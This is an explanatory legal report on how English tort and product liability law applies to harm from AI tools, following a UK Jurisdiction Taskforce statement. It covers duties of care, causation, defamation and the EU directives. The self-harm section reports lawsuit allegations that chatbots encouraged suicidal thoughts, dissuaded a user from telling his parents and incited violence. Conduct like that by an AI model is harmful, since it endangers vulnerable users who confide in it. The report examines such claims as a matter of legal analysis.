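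The foundation model developer is the hardest of the four for the patient to sue. People can use a general-purpose model for a very wide range of purposes, and the Taskforce thinks its developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. If the company never expected anyone to use its model to read chest scans, the patient probably has no claim against it. But Mandagere notes that the developer may owe a duty where a foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. A company that advertised its model to hospitals would struggle to argue that its use in a radiology tool was unforeseeable.

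### Misuse and the "source of danger"

Nobody in the hospital example meant any harm, but in other cases a criminal uses an AI system to hurt someone and then disappears, so the victim sues the developer. English law rarely holds one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. The Taskforce compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some buyers will misuse its products. The criminal's independent decision normally breaks the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the injury, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

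A developer might still be liable if the AI was "obviously dangerous", or if the developer could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. The Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a company would be responsible for creating a "source of danger" if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could use it to cause certain kinds of harm. It expected such cases to be rare, and thought the facts would have to be more extreme for more general-purpose systems. The Taskforce had taken much the same view in its draft.

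English judges have shown some willingness to consider claims of this kind. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a shipbroker had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking yards were dangerous. As in *Tulip Trading*, the Court of Appeal held only that a duty of care was arguable, in this case because the broker had created a source of danger. The broker also knew where one particular ship was likely to go and what would happen there, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model knows only that some of its many users will misuse it.

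A&O Shearman doubt the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences. They cite security agencies' warnings that new models could greatly increase cybersecurity threats. Another difference is that a manufacturer loses control of a knife after selling it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can often monitor requests and block a user. The exception for preventable misuse may therefore matter more for AI than the comparison suggests. Even so, A&O Shearman expect successful claims to be very rare. Courts are reluctant to impose a duty towards an unlimited class of people, and a developer with extensive safeguards may well have taken reasonable care.

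### False statements by chatbots

Suppose a chatbot on the trust's website wrongly tells the patient that they don't need a follow-up scan. A claim for negligent misstatement generally requires a false statement that a person made, authorised or adopted. No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. The draft noted that a Canadian court had held an airline liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website.

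The Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat the chatbot's statement as the trust's own if the trust had presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A business implies that its chatbot has this authority by putting it on its website, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The patient would still have to show that the trust owed them a duty of care and that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The trust's carelessness would be in how it chose, tested or deployed the chatbot, since software cannot be careless.

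A provider is less likely to be liable if it clearly warns that the output comes from AI and that nobody has checked it, though it may still imply that it developed and tested the tool properly. The company that built the underlying model is unlikely to count as having made the statement.

Deceit is much harder to prove. The developer or user must have meant the AI to produce the false statement, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must have intended someone to believe it. They need not have read the statement, so someone who sets up a chatbot to mislead customers could be liable for its false messages.

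The Taskforce changed its approach most on defamation law, which protects reputations and applies only to those who publish the damaging statement. The draft distinguished primary publishers, who create the material, from secondary publishers, who pass on other people's material and have some protection under statute. It was unclear which category fitted the developer of a system that writes its own sentences. The test in the final statement is instead whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication.

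A company that uses AI to write articles for its website will usually meet that test, as will anyone who reviews the output before publication. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say that a foundation model developer that only licensed its model might also count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. The statutory defences fit AI badly. For example, the website operators' defence in the Defamation Act 2013 assumes that a "poster" wrote the statement, and it is unclear who that would be when AI wrote it.

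Reviewing AI output makes a company responsible as an editor, but it can also help the company. Whittaker notes that several common defences are not available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. A professional who skips the review may also be negligent.

### Chatbots and self-harm

APIL asked the Taskforce to consider who would be liable if a mental health chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves or others. It raised this when discussing false statements, but encouragement need not be false, and the injury is physical. The ordinary rules of negligence fit better. Under those rules, a developer may owe a duty of care where foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm.

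Mandagere relates that principle to *Raine v OpenAI*, a claim filed in California in August 2025. The claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to Mr Raine's suicide by encouraging his suicidal thoughts and dissuading him from telling his parents about them. They argue that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service where users talk to invented characters, faces similar claims. Counsel's *Chatbot-related harm* describes one, filed in Texas in December 2024, which concerns users aged 17 and 11 and alleges that the service incited self-harm and violence.

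An English court would not have to follow the American decisions. On the Taskforce's reasoning, a claimant would probably have a stronger case against the maker of a companion or mental health chatbot than against the developer of a general-purpose model, because the maker can more easily foresee that vulnerable people will confide in the chatbot. But if many people are known to confide in a general-purpose chatbot, its developer would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

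### When the injured person is partly to blame

Unlike the draft, the final statement also covers contributory negligence. If the injured person was partly at fault, a judge can reduce the damages according to that person's share of the responsibility. The Taskforce says the defence can "reduce but not extinguish" liability, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

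The Taskforce expects the defence to succeed more often against businesses than against private users. A business might have ignored the instructions or failed to step in when errors first appeared. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's example of a private user, in which an AI system suggests a driving route across "soft, tidal sands". A driver who knows the danger, crosses the beach anyway and then claims the cost of recovering the car should expect reduced damages. The hospital patient did nothing comparable, because the patient neither chose the tool nor saw its output.

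## July to December 2026: proving causation and claiming for defective software

A patient who proves someone was careless with an AI tool can still lose, because the patient must also prove the carelessness caused the harm. A claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 needs no proof of carelessness, but the Act probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) pressed the Taskforce on both problems during the consultation. The final statement helps more with proving causation than with claiming for defective software.

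### What the patient has to prove

Under the "but for" test, the claimant must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's breach. If a tool missed a tumour, the patient must prove that a properly made tool would have marked it, that the radiologist would have acted on the mark, and that earlier treatment would have led to a better result. The last point has nothing to do with AI, but failing to prove it can defeat a claim by itself. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of recovery from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation because the patient would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment.

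A claimant often does not need to show why an AI system did what it did. If a solicitor files an invented case supplied by a chatbot, the client can prove the loss without knowing why the chatbot invented it. Causation is harder to prove when the claimant must show what a better system would have done. Enyo Law point out that nobody may be able to recover the system's reasoning afterwards. The Taskforce accepted this in both versions of its statement, but thought such problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields (the draft's wording, quoted by Mishcon de Reya).

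### Missing records and repeated runs

If evidence is missing because the defendant failed to keep it, a judge can draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), for example, an employer had never measured the noise on its ships, so the Court of Appeal treated a deafened worker's evidence generously. Mandagere gives two AI examples: an application developer might have failed to make its product record certain inputs, or a professional might have failed to write down why they trusted an output. In both, the defendant ought to have kept the record, and the rule is less likely to apply to a company that had no reason to keep logs.

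Experts can fill other gaps by experiment. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, which are controls on what a system may do. This gives AI claimants an advantage over many other injured people, because an expert can rerun the software but not a patient's illness. For example, the expert can put the same scan through a corrected version of the tool. If that version marks the tumour the original missed, the patient has strong evidence about their own case. If a system gives varying answers to the same input, the expert can run it many times and count how often it finds the tumour.

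The experiment needs the original scan, the version of the model in use that day and its settings. Enyo Law therefore advises lawyers to think early about preserving audit logs, test documents and model cards, which are developers' summaries of what a model is for and how it performs. The developer will usually hold most of this material, and APIL doubts that injured people will get access to it, especially before they start a claim.

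### What error rates can prove

If nobody can rerun the scan, the patient may have only the tool's overall error rates as evidence. Suppose, using figures invented for this report, that a sound tool misses 10 tumours in every 100 and a carelessly made one misses the same 10 plus five more. If nothing distinguishes this patient from the other 14 whose tumours were missed, the chance that the fault caused the miss is 5 in 15, or one in three. The claim fails because a claimant must show a chance above 50%. If the faulty tool missed 25 tumours instead, the chance would be 15 in 25, or 60%, and the claim could succeed.

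On these assumptions, the fault must more than double the number of misses for any patient to win. A developer whose carelessness raised the number from 10 to 19 would owe nothing to any of the 19, although nine of them would have had a correct result from a sound tool.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both tools fail on the same scans. Suppose the faulty tool still misses 15 tumours but catches four of the 10 that the sound tool would have missed. Only six of its misses would then have happened anyway, so the fault caused nine of the 15, or 60%. The overall error rates are the same, but it is now more likely than not that the fault caused the tool to miss a given patient's tumour. The first calculation therefore gives only a minimum, and results for individual scans would be far more useful than the totals.

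Even 60% might not be enough, because English judges are wary of deciding one person's case from figures about a group. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), which concerned a cancer linked to asbestos, several Supreme Court justices doubted that statistics could prove causation without other evidence about the particular claimant.

### Exceptions to the "but for" test

When several careless parties contribute to one harm that would have happened even without any one of them, English law may accept proof that a defendant made a "material contribution" to the damage. Judges have used this principle mainly in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence. Clyde & Co report that the Taskforce added it to the final statement, noting that the Supreme Court had recently endorsed it more generally, and saw "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI.

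The Taskforce's example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, has two waste plants, one run by people and one using AI. Each carelessly releases the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. If one plant's waste alone would have left the river below the threshold, each plant passes the ordinary test, because the harm would not have happened without its waste, so this version does not obviously need the exception.

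Suppose there is a third plant, and any two of the three release enough waste to cross the threshold. Each owner can then truthfully argue that its own waste made no difference. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), an insurance case, the Supreme Court gave the similar example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. An AI tool could raise the same problem if several firms supplied flawed training data and the tool would still have failed if any one firm's data had been left out.

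The Court of Appeal has reaffirmed that judges should try to decide a case on the "but for" test first, and turn to material contribution only if that test gives no answer for either side, according to LexisNexis. Material contribution would not help the patient with a 5-in-15 chance, who can show only a higher risk, because the fault may have contributed nothing to the missed diagnosis.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine which exposure was responsible, so every employer could blame the others. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a worker to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease.

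On that test the patient could win, since five extra misses in every 100 is a real increase in risk. But judges keep the exception narrow. In a recent case about Covid deaths in care homes, the claimants tried to present an increased risk of infection as a material contribution to harm. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that the judge refused because this would bring *Fairchild* into ordinary disease claims without its safeguards. *Fairchild* did not apply either, because it requires that causation be inherently impossible to prove with current science. A case in which someone merely lost the logs would not meet that requirement, and an opaque model that experts can still test may not meet it either.

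A&O Shearman say that no court has applied the *Fairchild* exception outside personal injury, though the Taskforce notes that some people think it should apply more widely. The case shows that judges can make exceptions to the ordinary test, but it is not yet clear whether they will make one for AI.

### Who can afford to bring the claim

APIL worried that injured people might not find lawyers. The draft had suggested that the law "may well" treat factual causation differently where evidence is hard to obtain, but left open whether it would do so with AI. APIL replied that a law firm would take a very large risk on such a case, because it might have little evidence and could not predict the judge's approach. APIL wanted clear direction on errors with no obvious human fault, such as those from biased training data. It also asked whether people harmed by the same AI system could use the existing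 rules on group litigation.

Lavy, who led the drafting, considers the gap more theoretical than real. That is reasonable as a view of the legal rules, since judges have several ways to deal with missing evidence, but it does not answer APIL's point about cost. Someone has to pay for the experts before anyone knows whether the claim will succeed, and a claim for a modest injury may not be worth the expense.

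Contracts can make the problem worse by separating the company that holds the evidence from the company that pays. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Such a deployer may need the developer's records to defend itself and to recover its losses, so it would be wise to secure access to them in the contract.

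### When the AI's own behaviour causes the harm

A careless defendant can also escape liability if a later event breaks the chain of causation. A criminal's misuse of an AI system will usually break it, as in the Taskforce's comparison with knives. It is less clear whether unexpected behaviour by the system itself should do so.

According to the draft, AI outputs do not fit the usual categories of intervening event, which are the acts of other people and natural events such as floods. Freshfields explain that autonomous acts by AI are closer to human decisions, which often break the chain of causation. However, an injured person can usually sue the human who made the decision, but cannot sue the AI. The Taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

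This largely meets one of APIL's objections. APIL feared that if a system learned new behaviour, a court might treat the learning as a break in the chain of causation, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. Under the final statement, new behaviour breaks the chain only if it is of an unforeseeable kind, and a company that sells a system designed to keep learning should expect its behaviour to change. Much will depend on how broadly a judge describes the "kind" of act. Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills sends money to a fraudster through a series of steps that nobody could have foreseen. The act was still foreseeable if the judge describes it broadly, as paying the wrong person.

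Pinsent Masons conclude from the statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman, however, report the Taskforce's warning that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. The warning concerns agents that carry out long tasks with little human input, and groups of agents that can behave unpredictably together.

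The Taskforce's wording supports A&O Shearman's caution more than Pinsent Masons' rule. The Taskforce treats the level of autonomy as one factor, along with the system's capabilities and the supervision it received or should have received, and does not say that liability rises with autonomy. Autonomy is no excuse for a developer who could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but a more autonomous system is more likely to do something nobody could foresee.

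The sensible reading of "highly likely" is that a careless developer can rarely escape liability by blaming the AI's own decision. It cannot mean that developers are liable for every autonomous act, because the Taskforce says elsewhere that people generally bear their own losses unless someone else was at fault. The claimant still has to prove a duty of care and a breach.

### A fridge is a product, but software probably isn't

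Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused death, personal injury or damage to private property. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act does not cover purely financial loss.

The Act applies to goods and electricity, including components of other products, so AI inside a smart fridge counts as part of the fridge. According to Clyde & Co, English law has not generally treated software as a product unless it forms part of a physical item, and the Taskforce rejected the argument that using electrical processes to carry its output makes AI electricity. Mills & Reeve conclude that most chatbots and professional AI tools fall outside the Act. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought a diagnostic tool as a download or as part of a scanner,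 even if the same fault caused the same injury.

The draft gave the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The owner need only show that the fridge was defective, whether the AI or a faulty capacitor started the fire. The Taskforce did not expect AI to complicate such cases. APIL called this misleading. It argued that the manufacturer might blame the company that made the AI chip, which would probably be abroad, and that the owner might also have to rule out an extension cord as the cause. If the fire followed a software update, the owner would have the fridge but no access to the software.

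APIL's point about the chip maker is the weakest of these. Under the Act, a product's safety includes the safety of its components, so the fridge's manufacturer cannot normally avoid liability by showing that a component was to blame. The difficulty of proving how a fire began is much more serious. In *Hufford v Samsung Electronics (UK) Ltd* (2014), which did not involve AI, a man sued under the Act after a fire at his home in which a Samsung fridge-freezer burned. The court dismissed the claim because he had proved neither a defect in the appliance nor where the fire had started, according to Counsel's report of the case.

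It is unclear how the Act applies to software updates, because Parliament wrote it for products that stay much the same after sale. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so it might escape liability for a fridge that was safe when sold and became dangerous after an update. APIL also asked whether the ten-year limit on claims would restart with each update, and whether a consumer who downloads an update from abroad might count as its importer.

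### Self-driving cars

Parliament has already made special rules for one kind of AI product, self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must compensate people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove a defect or find out why the software failed.

The Act covers only vehicles that the Secretary of State has listed. When APIL replied to the consultation in February 2026, the list was empty, although cars that largely steer themselves under a driver's supervision were already on British roads. The draft statement omitted the Act, and neither Mishcon de Reya nor Mills & Reeve mentions it among the final statement's additions. The Act deserved discussion because it shows how Parliament can give victims a defendant who will pay and leave the companies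 to argue about causation afterwards.

### How the EU deals with software and proof

The 1987 Act implemented an EU directive that the EU has since replaced with Directive 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new directive into national law. It expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Like the 1987 Act, it leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but it lightens that burden.

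A court must presume that a product was defective if, for example, the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates they control.

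According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*, the withdrawn directive, by contrast, kept the requirement of fault but covered harm from an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, whatever the system's level of risk. The claimant would have had to prove a relevant breach of duty, show that the breach had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output had caused the damage. The court could then have presumed the link between breach and output, which is the hardest part to prove when a system is opaque.

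| | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Directive 2024/2853 | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant prove fault? | No | No | Yes, in most cases |
| Standalone software | Probably outside the Act | Covered | Covered if it is an AI system |
| Proof of causation | Claimant proves that the defect caused the damage | Same, but the court can presume the link in some cases | Court could presume the link between fault and output |

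The presumption would have been of limited help to the patient with a 5-in-15 chance, because the developer could have pointed out that, on the same figures, the tool would probably have missed the tumour anyway. The presumption would have mattered more where nobody had reliable figures, because the developer, rather than the patient, would then have lost for lack of evidence.

Britain may also change its product liability rules. The Law Commission announced a review on 31 July 2025, and Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) reported signs that the law might shift in consumers' favour. The Commission published its proposals on 8 October 2026. Adding only the word "software" to the 1987 Act would not answer APIL's questions about updates, importers and time limits.

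### Waiting for a case

The courts will probably take longer to test the AI statement than they took to test the cryptoassets statement. Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, wrote in September that English judgments on AI had mostly concerned its use in litigation, such as invented cases and AI-drafted witness statements, and that claims over the harm it causes would take time to work through the courts. A patient suing over a missed tumour would need expert evidence and probably a full trial, not just an interim hearing like the one in the bitcoin case. If the hospital settled first, no judge would rule on the statement.
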